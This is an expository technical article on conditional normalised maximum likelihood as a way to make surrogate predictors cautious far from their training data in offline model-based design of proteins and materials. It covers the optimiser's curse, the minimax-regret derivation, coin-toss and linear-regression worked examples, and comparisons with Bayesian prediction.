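# Normalised maximum likelihood for making learned predictors cautious on inputs far from their training data

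## What goes wrong when an input is optimised against a learned predictor

Normalised maximum likelihood (NML) is a statistical method that predicts the label of a new input by refitting a model once for every label the input could have. It spreads its probability widely when many of those labels would fit. Machine-learning researchers have proposed it as a remedy for a problem in computer-aided design, where a program that searches for the input a learned model scores highest tends to return one that the model scores far too high.

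Suppose a laboratory wants a brighter fluorescent protein and already has a table of proteins it has made, each with a measured brightness. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, lists a benchmark of this kind with 56,086 entries, each a chain of 237 amino acids. Each position can hold any of twenty amino acids, so there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible chains, and making and measuring even one takes time and money. The laboratory therefore trains a model on the table and searches by computer for the chain with the highest predicted brightness before making and measuring any more proteins.

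This is offline model-based optimisation. We have an unknown function f, here the true brightness, and a fixed dataset of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of designs and their scores. The task is to find an x with a high f(x) without taking new measurements during the search. In Bayesian optimisation and similar methods, new measurements correct the model's wrong guesses, but an offline search gets no such correction.

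The laboratory could avoid the risk by choosing the brightest protein in the table, but then it would gain nothing. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple reason to expect that a better design can be found. If the score is a sum of contributions from separate parts of the design, the table may contain the best version of every part but no design that has them all, and a model that learns the contributions can combine them. The combination is then out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs in the training data. Some inputs are further from the training data than others (a chain with forty unfamiliar mutations is further than a chain with one), and a search for improvement nearly always has to move some distance away from it.

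### The surrogate and how people train it

The model that stands in for the true function is the surrogate. In its probabilistic form it gives a distribution p(y | x, θ) over scores y for each design x, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The usual measure of how badly it predicted a measured score is the log loss, −log p(y | x, θ), which is small when the model gave the actual score a high probability. For a bell-shaped prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log loss is

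(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + log(σ√(2π)).

With a prediction of 50 and a σ of 10, the log loss is 3.7 for a measured score of 60 and 7.7 for a measured score of 80, using natural logarithms.

Maximum likelihood means choosing the θ that gives the observed data the highest probability, or equivalently the lowest total log loss over the table. When σ is fixed, only the squared error in the formula depends on θ, so fitting a neural network by least squares is the same as fitting it by maximum likelihood.

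The search comes next. Write f̂(x) for the surrogate's predicted score. Plain gradient ascent starts from a known design and repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∇f̂(xₜ),

where the gradient ∇f̂ points in the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest and η sets the length of the step. Amino acids are discrete, so for proteins designers usually first translate the chain into continuous numbers. The parameters θ now stay fixed and the input moves, which reverses the roles the two had in training.

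### Why likelihood training leaves distant inputs unconstrained

The total log loss is a sum over the rows of the table, so it has no term for a protein that nobody has measured. The simplest surrogate has one weight for each amino acid at each position and adds up the weights that apply to a given protein. If no measured protein has tryptophan at position 120, the weight for it is multiplied by zero in every row, and the likelihood is the same whether that weight is +30 or −30. Training by gradient steps leaves it at its random starting value. A penalty on large weights would pull it to zero, but the table gives no support for zero either.

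A neural network shares its parameters among all inputs, so its predictions away from the training data depend on its architecture, its starting weights and the shape it took to fit that data. But training does not select those predictions for accuracy, and *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Fu and Levine, 2021) says that model fitting "often has little control" over them. *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (Brookes, Park and Listgarten, 2019) shows the effect in a one-dimensional experiment, which built a true function from two bumps and trained a small network on noisy samples from half of the domain. Beyond the samples, the network's prediction kept rising while the true function fell rapidly to zero. A second network, trained on samples from the whole domain, had no such serious fault.

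A surrogate can be right almost everywhere and still miss the few facts that determine where the optimum lies. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that some classes of function are easy to learn from samples and easy to optimise with queries, yet impossible to optimise from samples alone. One such class is maximum coverage, where the task is to pick a limited number of sets that together cover as many items as possible. A greedy algorithm that can query the function always gets at least 63% of the best coverage, but no algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of it from a polynomial number of samples. These proofs cover every algorithm, including NML, so a cautious predictor can only help on problems easier than the worst case. The paper also proves that, for several kinds of problem, it is enough for the surrogate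 to be accurate along the optimiser's own path.

### How a search selects the errors

A search keeps the high predictions and discards the low ones, so upward and downward errors in the unconstrained values do not cancel out. If they did, these values would do little harm.

In a simple example, 100 candidate proteins all have a true score of 50. The predictor is unbiased, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The laboratory picks the candidate with the highest prediction. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the average distance between the smallest and largest of 100 standard normal draws as 5.015. By symmetry, the largest is on average half that distance above the mean, or about 2.5 standard deviations. The chosen candidate's predicted score is therefore about 75 on average, 25 above its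 true score.

Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, a term from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). The standard correction is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which lowers the high estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains this with worked numbers. The correction works well when the analyst knows how large the errors are, but this is usually unknown for a surrogate far from its training data.

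The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) prove that for unbiased errors of this general kind, the inflation is at most 2σ√(ln N) for N candidates, and that no slower-growing bound can hold. In the example, the bound is 43 and the actual inflation is 25. Screening a million candidates instead of a hundred would raise the winner's predicted score only to about 98.

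In this example the laboratory's only loss is disappointment, because every candidate was equally good. It loses real value when some predictions have larger errors than others. Suppose one of the 100 candidates were instead a protein close to the training data, with a true value of 60 and a prediction of exactly 60. It would be the best choice by a clear margin, but the search would select it only if the predictions for all 99 others were below 60, which happens less than once in ten million trials. The search would almost always select the unreliable candidate with the largest overestimate instead. Since errors tend to be largest far from the training data, this pushes the choice away from that data.

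Even rare errors can put an over-predicted candidate at the top of the ranking. Suppose the surrogate badly over-predicts one protein in a hundred. A check on a randomly chosen protein would miss the problem 99% of the time, but a pool of 100 contains at least one over-predicted protein 63% of the time, and if the error is large enough, that protein ranks first. Ma and Zhao also show that a surrogate can explain nearly all the variance in the true scores and still rank the worst candidate first.

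Gradient ascent leads to larger errors than picking the best candidate from a random pool, because it actively seeks out inputs where the surrogate overestimates. The surrogate is the truth plus an error, f̂ = f + e, so each step follows the gradient ∇f + ∇e. Where the true function is flat, each step only increases the error. The size of this effect depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Suppose each of the 237 positions offers two amino acids that are truly equivalent, but the surrogate wrongly scores one at +1 and the other at −1. The error of a random chain is then the sum of 237 coin flips, with a standard deviation of about 15, so the best of 100 random chains has an error of about 39. Gradient ascent takes the +1 at every position and ends with an error of 237.

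Model exploitation occurs when the optimiser reaches inputs that the surrogate scores far above their true value. Kim and colleagues call it objective hacking and treat it as a form of reward hacking, the wider problem of systems that score well on a flawed measure of success. In their review, they describe accurate estimation beyond the available data as central to the field's difficulties.

### Measuring exploitation

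Measuring exploitation of the predictor requires both the gap between the predicted and true scores at the chosen input, f̂(x) − f(x), and the true score f(x). A search that never left the training data would have a small gap, because predictions are accurate there, but would improve nothing. A high true score could come from a trustworthy predictor or from a lucky search.

Brookes and colleagues tested eight search methods on fluorescent proteins. They fitted a statistical model to real measurements and treated its output as the true brightness, since nobody could synthesise every protein a search proposes. They then trained surrogates by maximum likelihood on 5,000 proteins from the dimmest fifth of the data, ran the searches against them, and recorded the predicted and true brightness of the proposed proteins at each step. Errors in the surrogates clearly misled the three methods that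 used no information about where the training data lay. Like most evidence in the field, this result is weakened by its use of a model's output as the truth.

A study of superconductors by Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, shows how far the two numbers can come apart. (They call the surrogate the "oracle", a word that many other papers keep for the true function.) The aim was a material that superconducts at the highest possible temperature, in kelvin. They ran each search once with a fixed surrogate and once with a surrogate that they retrained during the search, on the same data but with more weight on points resembling the current candidates. Three of their six search methods gave these results for the designs with the highest predictions:

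| Search method | Prediction error, fixed | Median true score, fixed | Prediction error, retrained | Median true score, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression | 7.4 | 43.4 | 12.7 | 71.4 |
| Conditioning by adaptive sampling | 17.2 | 51.5 | 12.9 | 76.4 |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary search | 27,493 | 42.1 | 9,500 | 50.2 |

The evolutionary search is an extreme case of exploitation, with a root-mean-square prediction error of more than 27,000 kelvin on materials that superconduct at about 42 kelvin. Reward-weighted regression had the most accurate predictions of the three methods, but its designs were hardly better. When retraining raised its true score by 28 kelvin, its prediction error also rose. Root-mean-square error counts underestimates as well as overestimates, so it is only a rough substitute for the signed gap between predicted and true values.

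Most published comparisons report only the designs' true scores, not what the surrogate predicted for them. Each method usually proposes a batch of 128 designs, and the comparison gives the true scores of the best design (the 100th percentile) and the median one (the 50th percentile), rescaled so that 0 and 1 are the worst and best scores in the dataset. The median is more informative about exploitation, because a batch with one good design and 127 that exploit the surrogate's errors would still do very well at the 100th percentile.

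How bad the problem gets also depends on the data. *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that under gradient ascent the surrogate's predictions rose consistently and diverged from the true scores. Yet even a surrogate trained on a subset cut at the 60th percentile of fitness could lead to decent designs.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

A surrogate that outputs a single number can overestimate "without warning", as *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) puts it. Researchers call several remedies conservative, but they use the word to mean two different things.

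Fu and Levine call a prediction "conservative" when it spreads its probability across many possible scores for an unfamiliar input. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, use the word for a pessimistic score, set below the best guess where the model is unsure. Their method trains the surrogate to give low values to the inputs that gradient ascent would otherwise find, aiming never to exceed the true score on those inputs.

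NML supplies a spread-out prediction but doesn't specify which score the optimiser should maximise, and that choice matters. Suppose most measured proteins score around 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. For a very strange protein, a prediction that spreads its probability evenly over the whole scale reflects complete ignorance, but its mean is 50. An optimiser that maximises the mean will choose the strange protein over a familiar one with a reliable prediction of 40. Subtracting one standard deviation, about 29, lowers the strange protein's score to 21 and reverses the choice.

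## Building the NML prediction for one new input

To predict the label of a new input x, the method needs a training table of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), a family of models p(y | x, θ) and a list of the labels that x could have. For protein brightness, the labels could be bins of width ten on a scale from 0 to 100.

1. Take one candidate label y from the list and add the pair (x, y) to the table, as if the laboratory had measured it.
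2. Refit the model to the enlarged table by maximum likelihood, counting the new row exactly as much as each old one. Call the resulting parameters θ̂(y).
3. Read off p(y | x, θ̂(y)), the probability that this refitted model gives to its own label.
4. Remove the added row and repeat with the next candidate until the list is finished.
5. Add up the probabilities from step 3 and divide each of them by the sum.

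In symbols,

q(y | x) = p(y | x, θ̂(y)) / C(x), with C(x) = Σ p(y′ | x, θ̂(y′)),

where the sum runs over all candidate labels y′. C(x) is the normaliser, and q is the conditional NML prediction (CNML), which some papers call predictive NML or pNML.

Suppose a surrogate sorts proteins into dim, medium and bright. One new protein has many close relatives in the table and another resembles nothing in it. With invented but possible numbers, the computation might look like this:

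| | Dim | Medium | Bright | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar protein: trained surrogate | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Familiar protein: each refit on its own label | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 1.05 |
| Familiar protein: CNML | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Strange protein: trained surrogate | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Strange protein: each refit on its own label | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 2.76 |
| Strange protein: CNML | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 1 |

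The trained surrogate gives the strange protein a 90% chance of being bright, so a search would pick it. But if the model is refitted with that protein labelled "dim", it gives "dim" a probability of 88%, because few other rows in the table conflict with the new one. All three labels fit about equally well when added this way, so CNML spreads its probability over them. For the familiar protein, the refits stay close to the original model because the table already contains measurements of related proteins.

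The normaliser is never below 1. The original maximum-likelihood model already fits the old rows as well as any model in the family can, so a refit can improve on it only by giving the new label more probability. Each number in step 3 is therefore at least as large as the original model's probability for the same label, and the original model's probabilities add up to 1. The normaliser is at most the number of labels, which it reaches when every refit gives its own label a probability of 1. The prediction is then uniform.

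Ordinary training minimises a loss once and uses the resulting parameters for every later input. CNML instead refits the model on the whole table at prediction time, once per label for each new input. A search that moved 128 designs through 50 steps, with 40 candidate labels, would need 256,000 refits. Zhou and Levine (2020) point out in *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood* that a single prediction with a large neural network can take hours of training. Practical versions therefore approximate the refits.

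### Regret and Shtarkov's distribution for whole sequences

Dividing by the sum turns the numbers into probabilities, and it is also the exact solution to a worst-case problem from data compression.

A probability distribution q over messages corresponds to a code that spends about −log₂ q bits on each message, so likely messages get short codes. Shtar'kov (1987), in *Universal Sequential Coding of Single Messages*, looked for a code that would work when nobody knows the statistics of the source, with one bound on the wasted length that holds for every message. The waste is measurable against the model that fits the message best in hindsight. For a sequence yⁿ = (y₁, …, yₙ), the regret of q is

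R(q, yⁿ) = log [ max_θ p(yⁿ | θ) / q(yⁿ) ],

which is the log loss of q minus the log loss of that best-fitting model. The maximised likelihoods can't serve as a code themselves, because over all possible messages they add up to more than 1. Shtarkov's solution was to divide them by their sum:

q_NML(yⁿ) = max_θ p(yⁿ | θ) / Σ max_θ p(zⁿ | θ), summing over all sequences zⁿ.

For two tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the bias that best fits each sequence gives two heads a likelihood of 1 and heads-then-tails a likelihood of ¼. The four possible sequences (HH, HT, TH and TT) have maximised likelihoods of 1, ¼, ¼ and 1. NML divides each by their sum, 2.5, to get probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The regret is log₂ 2.5, or 1.32 bits, whichever sequence occurs.

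Jorma Rissanen extended this distribution to general families of models and made it part of the minimum description length principle, which selects the explanation that describes the data most briefly. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) presents the principle as an extension of penalised likelihood and Bayesian methods that uses worst-case instead of average-case analysis. The description length is the log loss of the best-fitting model plus the logarithm of the normaliser (Suzuki, Fukuzawa and Yamanishi, 2024, *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models*). Adding models to a family can increase the log-normaliser but never reduce it, so this term penalises flexibility.

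In the two-toss example, a fair coin describes any sequence in 2 bits. The family of all biases describes two heads in 0 + 1.32 bits and heads-then-tails in 2 + 1.32 bits, where the 1.32 bits are the penalty for the family's flexibility. The principle therefore selects the flexible family after two heads and the fair coin after one of each. CNML uses the same quantity to measure how flexible the family still is at one particular input once it has to fit the training data.

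Whole-sequence NML is awkward to use for prediction because it requires the sequence length in advance. For example, the probability that a series of coin tosses starts with two heads is 0.4 if the tossing stops there, but 31/78, or about 0.397, if a third toss will follow. The number of sequences in the sum also grows exponentially with their length. For continuous outcomes, an integral replaces the sum. *Relations Between the Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood Distributions and the Latent Information* (Kojima and Komaki, 2014) notes that the normaliser is infinite even for models as simple as the normal and the Poisson. Rissanen and Roos, in *Conditional NML Universal Models*, therefore treated the earlier data as given and normalised over the next outcome only.

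### Why CNML has the smallest worst-case regret

In supervised learning the training table and the new input are known, and only one label is missing. Fogel and Feder (2018), in *Universal Supervised Learning for Individual Data*, describe the task as competing with a "genie" who knows that label. A genie with a free choice of model would be too strong an opponent. In a rich family some model gives any label a probability of 1, whatever the training data, and the best defence would be to predict uniformly everywhere. Their genie therefore knows all n + 1 pairs, but not which of them is the test, and has to pick the model that fits all of them best. That model is θ̂(y), the refitted model for the true label. The regret of a prediction q is then

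R(q, y) = log [ p(y | x, θ̂(y)) / q(y | x) ].

CNML minimises the largest possible regret. When the CNML formula is substituted for q, the probability p(y | x, θ̂(y)) cancels, leaving a regret of log C(x) for every label. Any other prediction's probabilities also sum to 1, so that prediction must give at least one label a lower probability than CNML does, and its regret on that label is above log C(x). CNML is therefore the only minimiser, and log C(x) is the minimax regret. Statisticians call this an equaliser argument, and *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the same proof for whole sequences.

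For a coin, everything can be worked out by hand. Suppose k of n tosses came up heads. Adding a head and refitting gives heads a probability of (k+1)/(n+1), and adding a tail gives tails (n−k+1)/(n+1). The two numbers sum to (n+2)/(n+1), so the CNML probability of heads is

(k+1)/(n+2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession, a classical formula for the chance that a run of successes will continue.

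After three heads in three tosses, maximum likelihood gives heads a probability of 1, so a tail on the next toss would give an infinite log loss. Refitting with each possible next outcome included gives probabilities of 1 for heads and ¼ for tails. These sum to the normaliser, 5/4, and dividing by it gives CNML probabilities of 0.8 for heads and 0.2 for tails. The regret is log(1/0.8) on heads and log(0.25/0.2) on tails, both equal to log 1.25, or about 0.22 in natural logarithms. Giving heads a probability of 0.9 would lower the regret on heads to 0.11 but raise it to 0.92 on tails. Giving heads 0.7 would raise the regret on heads to 0.36.

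The normaliser falls towards 1 as data accumulate. It is 2 before the first toss, when CNML is uniform, and about 1.01 after a hundred tosses. Fogel and Feder propose log C(x) as a measure of how well the training data determine the label of a particular input. Log C(x) is zero if the choice of label doesn't change the fitted parameters.

The second guarantee is that the log loss of CNML exceeds that of the original maximum-likelihood model by at most log C(x), whatever the label. This holds because each refit gives its own label at least as much probability as the original model did. The log loss of maximum likelihood can exceed that of CNML by any amount, as the coin's tail shows. On a familiar input, log C(x) is close to zero, so the log loss of CNML is at most slightly higher than that of maximum likelihood.

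Both guarantees are relative to the chosen model family. If no model in the family describes the truth well, the genie's loss is also large, so NML can have a small regret and still have a large loss. The equaliser argument shows that NML minimises the regret for the least favourable label, however unlikely that label is. This doesn't imply that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that labels with a predicted probability of 30% occur 30% of the time.

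We can also choose how much weight to give the new row. Fogel and Feder consider multiplying the log-likelihood of the training data by a factor λ before refitting. After three heads, this changes the prediction for heads to (1+3λ)/(2+3λ), which is 0.5 at λ = 0, 0.8 at λ = 1 and 0.97 at λ = 10, and approaches the maximum likelihood prediction as λ grows. CNML uses λ = 1, which counts the imagined measurement as one ordinary measurement. This is a natural convention, but the equaliser argument can't justify it because the argument works equally well for other values of λ.

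Fogel and Feder also concede that their comparison may seem "unfair", since the learner knows which point is the test and the genie doesn't. They propose an alternative that leaves out each of the n + 1 points in turn and averages the regret. They found upper bounds for this version but no exact solution.

With continuous scores, the normaliser can be infinite even in the conditional form. A few earlier observations usually make it finite for coins and other outcomes without inputs, but a new input can have a feature that the table lacks. In the additive protein surrogate, where no measured protein has tryptophan at position 120, a refit can set the weight for that amino acid to match any score exactly. Every score on the number line then gets the same peak density, so the integral diverges. The designer has to fix a finite range of candidate scores, and for a completely unfamiliar input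 the prediction is uniform over that range.

### Variants under the same name

Versions of conditional NML refit the model to the same enlarged table but differ in which probabilities they then use. The formula above uses only the probability of the new label. The other common version uses the joint probability of the old data and the new label, so it measures regret on the whole sequence.

In the coin example, after three heads, the refit with a tail gives heads a probability of ¾. The next-label version uses only the probability of the new tail, ¼, and gives heads 0.8. The whole-sequence version uses the likelihood of all four tosses, (¾)³ × ¼ = 27/256, and compares it with a likelihood of 1 for four heads. This gives heads 256/283, or about 0.90. The probability is higher because the tail's refit also fits the three earlier heads less well, which lowers the likelihood of the whole sequence.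 Roos and Rissanen, in *On Sequentially Normalized Maximum Likelihood Models*, observe that the whole-sequence version reaches 80% after a single head, while Laplace's rule needs three. Kojima and Komaki list another version, which fits the parameters to the new outcomes alone. For one toss after three heads, it gives heads a probability of 1, the same as maximum likelihood.

The next-label version is optimal for each prediction but not for the whole sequence. For 1,000 successive predictions of a coin, Roos and Rissanen quote a bound that puts the total regret of the whole-sequence version below 3.95 in natural logarithms. Laplace's rule, which is the next-label version for a coin, reaches log 1001, or 6.91, if every toss is heads.

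The neural-network papers use the next-label version. Zhou and Levine define CNML this way, and Fu and Levine do the same in their work on design. *MURAL* (2021), a method for learning rewards in reinforcement learning, likewise compares its predictor with an oracle that has the true labels but doesn't know the test point. The next-label version is the right choice for an offline search because no true label arrives during the search, and each visited design is a separate one-label problem based on the same fixed table.

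Papers use the same names for different versions of NML. Rissanen and Roos use "conditional NML" for a formula that normalises the joint likelihood. Bartlett, Grünwald and colleagues (2013), in *Horizon-Independent Optimal Prediction with Log-Loss in Exponential Families*, reserve "sequential NML" for the whole-sequence version applied one step at a time, whereas Zhou and Levine treat that term as another name for their next-label CNML. With a small c, "cNML" stands for contextual NML, an algorithm from *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts* (2024) for making a long run of predictions as inputs arrive one by one. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) describes its optimality as similar to that of NML. A theorem about "CNML" may therefore concern a different prediction from the one in a neural-network paper, as the results on Bayesian prediction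 do.

### The link to Bayesian prediction

A Bayesian prediction averages over all the models in a family instead of picking the best one for each label. It weights each model by its likelihood on the training data and by a prior, a set of weights chosen before seeing the data. Jeffreys' prior makes these prior weights proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply data distinguishes a parameter value from nearby values.

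For a coin, Jeffreys' prior gives heads a probability of (k+½)/(n+1), a formula known as the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. As Bondaschi and Gastpar (2022), in *Alpha-NML Universal Predictors*, note, a uniform prior gives Laplace's rule instead, so for the coin next-label CNML is itself a Bayesian prediction. After unbroken runs of heads, the predictions compare as follows:

| Probability of another head | After 3 heads | After 30 heads |
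|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 1 |
| Whole-sequence CNML | 0.905 | 0.988 |
| Bayes with Jeffreys' prior | 0.875 | 0.984 |
| Next-label CNML | 0.800 | 0.969 |

As the sequence length n grows, the regret of whole-sequence NML rises like (d/2) log n for a model with d parameters in a suitably restricted range. Bartlett and colleagues report that Bayesian prediction with Jeffreys' prior is then asymptotically minimax too. For exponential families, a broad class that includes the normal, Poisson and coin-toss models, *Extendable MDL* (2013) proves that no other prior achieves this. Bartlett and colleagues show that, among exponential families with one parameter, NML and Bayesian prediction with Jeffreys' prior agree exactly at every sequence length only for the Gaussian, the Gamma, one member of the Tweedie class, and models that are transformations of these.

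*Laplace's rule of succession in information geometry* (2015) proves that in exponential families, the equal average of the maximum likelihood and next-label CNML predictions is close to the Bayesian prediction with Jeffreys' prior. After 30 heads, maximum likelihood gives 1 and next-label CNML gives 0.969, so the average is (1 + 0.969)/2 = 0.984, which matches the value for Jeffreys' prior in the table. Next-label CNML thus moves about twice as far from maximum likelihood as Jeffreys' prior does, and both gaps shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n. Kojima and Komaki study the next-label formula when it covers a growing block of future outcomes, and connect it in that setting with a different family of priors.

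These results place CNML among well-understood statistical methods when data are plentiful and the model is simple. They provide little information about how CNML behaves for a neural network on an input far from its training data, where neither condition holds.

### When several refitted models tie

The definition assumes that each enlarged table has one best-fitting model. If several models reach the same maximum likelihood, θ̂(y) is ambiguous, but this doesn't affect the NML prediction when the tied models make the same prediction for the new input. For example, if a protein has two amino acids that the table lacks at their positions, the additive surrogate can split the required correction between the two weights in infinitely many ways, but every split predicts the same score for that protein.

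Ties matter when the tied models disagree about the new input. Suppose a family has two models, A and B, and there are two labels, "dim" and "bright". Model A gives the old data a likelihood of 0.02 and the new protein a 0.9 chance of being bright. Model B fits the old data better, with a likelihood of 0.09, but gives "bright" only 0.2. With the label "bright" added, both models have a likelihood of 0.018, so they tie. With "dim" added, B has the higher likelihood, and it gives "dim" a probability of 0.8. If the tie is broken in favour of A, the CNML probability of "bright" is 0.9/1.7, or 0.53, and the minimax regret is log 1.7. If it is broken in favour of B, the probability is 0.2 and the regret is zero. The regret can therefore signal considerable doubt or none, depending on how the tie is broken.

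Fogel and Feder suggest either averaging over the tied models, which gives 0.41 here, or fixing one training procedure and using whatever model it returns. They also allow any training algorithm, such as a set number of gradient steps, in place of maximum likelihood. The division by the sum and the equaliser argument still work, provided the genie uses the same algorithm. Zhou and Levine choose the tied model that gives the proposed label the most probability, which is model A in the example. This follows the worst-case logic of the method because it makes the genie as hard to beat as the tie allows.

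Neural networks make this a practical problem, because training can end in many parameter settings that fit the table about equally well. When Zhou and Levine continued training a digit classifier with a test image and a proposed label added, the probability of that label often swung up and down instead of rising steadily. They compared taking the label's probability after five passes through the data with taking its highest probability during the last pass. Taking the highest value gave more cautious predictions, and on strongly rotated digits, which were unlike the training images, it also gave better calibration and a lower log loss.

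## How caution grows with distance from the data

In linear regression with a known noise level, every refit has a closed form, so we can calculate exactly how wide the CNML prediction becomes as an input moves away from the data. Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019) did this in *A New Look at an Old Problem*.

The surrogate here is a weighted sum of the design's features, y = x′θ + noise, where the noise is normal with mean zero and a known standard deviation σ. Let X be the table of training inputs, with one row per design, and let ŷ be the ordinary least-squares prediction for a new input x. The leverage of x is

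h = x′(X′X)⁻¹x.

It depends on the inputs alone, and it grows as x moves away from the directions that the training inputs cover.

Now add x to the table with a candidate label y and refit. The least-squares parameters move from θ̂ to

θ̂(y) = θ̂ + (X′X)⁻¹x (y − ŷ)/(1 + h).

Multiplying by x′ shows that the fitted value at x moves a fraction h/(1 + h) of the distance from ŷ to y, leaving a residual of (y − ŷ)/(1 + h). With h = 3, a candidate label 40 points above the prediction raises the fitted value by 30 and leaves a residual of 10. With h = 0.2, the same label raises the fitted value by only about 7 and leaves a residual of about 33. If σ is 10, the residual is one standard deviation when h = 3 and more than three when h = 0.2.

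The probability density that each refit gives to its own label is then

p(y | x, θ̂(y)) = exp(−(y − ŷ)² / (2σ²(1 + h)²)) / (σ√(2π)).

This curve is as high as a normal curve with standard deviation σ but 1 + h times as wide, so the area under it is 1 + h. That area is the normaliser, and the minimax regret is its logarithm, log(1 + h). Dividing by the normaliser gives the CNML prediction, a normal distribution centred on ŷ with standard deviation (1 + h)σ. (The paper's conclusion applies the factor to the variance, but its derivation applies it to the standard deviation.) The centre doesn't move, so the refits don't protect an optimiser that maximises the mean.

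Suppose the surrogate is a straight line with an intercept, and the table holds five proteins whose single feature takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The leverage is then h = 1/5 + x²/10. The last column of the table gives the spread of a Bayesian prediction with a flat prior, which treats all parameter values as equally plausible before seeing the data.

| Feature value of new protein | Leverage h | Minimax regret | CNML standard deviation | Bayesian standard deviation |
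|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 1.2σ | 1.1σ |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 1.6σ | 1.3σ |
| 5.29 | 3 | 1.39 | 4σ | 2σ |
| 8.83 | 8 | 2.20 | 9σ | 3σ |

Distance matters only relative to how far the training data spread in the same direction. Bibas and colleagues split the leverage into a sum over the principal directions uᵢ of the training inputs:

h = (1/N) Σ (x′uᵢ)² / ηᵢ,

where N is the number of training rows and ηᵢ is the mean square of the training inputs along direction uᵢ. Suppose there are 100 rows, with a mean square of 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another. A move of 10 units along the well-covered direction adds 0.01 to h, while a move of 1 unit along the other adds 1.

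Regression textbooks usually compute leverage for a point already in the dataset, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The leverage h used here becomes h/(1 + h) on that scale, so h = 3 becomes 0.75.

### Why CNML is wider than the Bayesian prediction

The flat-prior Bayesian prediction has a variance of (1 + h)σ², so its standard deviation is σ√(1 + h). Close to the data, √(1 + h) is about 1 + h/2, so CNML widens the prediction about twice as much as Bayes does, the same ratio as for the coin. Far from the data, the gap keeps growing because the CNML standard deviation rises with the square of the distance, while the Bayesian one rises only in proportion to the distance.

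If the linear model is correct, the Bayesian width is the right one. A new measurement differs from the least-squares prediction because of its own noise, which has variance σ², and the error in the estimated parameters, which adds variance hσ². At h = 3 the typical difference is therefore 2σ, and the CNML range of plus or minus one standard deviation contains 95% of new measurements instead of the nominal 68%. At h = 8 it contains 99.7%.

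This underconfidence adds less to the log loss than the overconfidence of maximum likelihood, which keeps the standard deviation at σ everywhere. Apart from a constant that all three methods share, the average log loss at h = 3 is 2.00 for maximum likelihood, 1.51 for CNML and 1.19 for Bayes, and at h = 8 it is 4.50, 2.25 and 1.60. CNML avoids most of the extra loss that maximum likelihood incurs relative to Bayes, but a statistician who trusts the linear model would do better with Bayes. The argument for CNML is that its guarantee for the least favourable label holds without any assumption about how the labels arise.

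### Regret as a measure of what the data can teach

Classical learning theory uses measures that describe a whole class of models, such as the VC dimension, which measures how many different labellings a class can reproduce. The minimax regret is specific to a single input. It involves adding an example to the training data, and Fogel and Feder compare it with measures of stability, which describe how much a trained model changes when a training example is altered or removed.

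The regret doesn't always grow with distance from the training data. Fogel and Feder simulated a model with a single barrier on the line from 0 to 1, where the label "1" has one probability to the left of the barrier and another to the right. The regret was highest around the barrier, in the middle of the training data, because a new label there can shift the best-fitting barrier. As the number of training examples N grew, this zone narrowed and the regret elsewhere fell roughly as 1/N. When the barrier was off-centre, the regret was higher on the side with fewer examples.

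In the linear case, distance matters more. Bibas and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to three random points between −1 and 1 and found that the regret across the interval was lowest near the points and rose away from them. But even at a measured point, an unpenalised quadratic through three points has a leverage of exactly 1. The curve passes through the original measurement without error, so refitting it with an imagined second measurement at the same place puts it halfway between the two. The CNML standard deviation there is 2σ.

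Fogel and Feder conjecture that ordinary likelihood training generalises well wherever the regret is small. They don't prove it, and it can hold only if the model class contains a good description of the truth.

### How much freedom to give the model

Leverage depends on the features the designer includes. In the five-protein example, adding a squared term to the line raises the leverage at 5.29 from 3 to 51, and the CNML standard deviation from 4σ to 52σ. The data are the same, but unlike a line, a parabola can bend to fit almost any label that far out.

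When a model has more parameters than training rows, some directions have no data. Even the smallest movement along one of them makes h infinite, so the CNML prediction becomes uniform, as it was for the unmeasured tryptophan. This is safe but useless for a search, because a protein with a trace of something new gets the same uniform prediction as one that resembles nothing in the table.

Models with few parameters can have the same problem. Zhou and Levine illustrate it with logistic regression, which divides a plane into two classes along a straight line. The trained model assigned a query point away from the data to the blue class with high confidence. When they refitted it with each of the two labels in turn, both labels were consistent with the training points, so CNML gave a near-uniform prediction, as it did over most of the plane away from the training points. When a straight line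 can separate the two classes in the training points and the query, whichever label the query has, increasing the weights in each refit pushes the probability of every point's label towards 1, including the query's, so the normaliser approaches 2.

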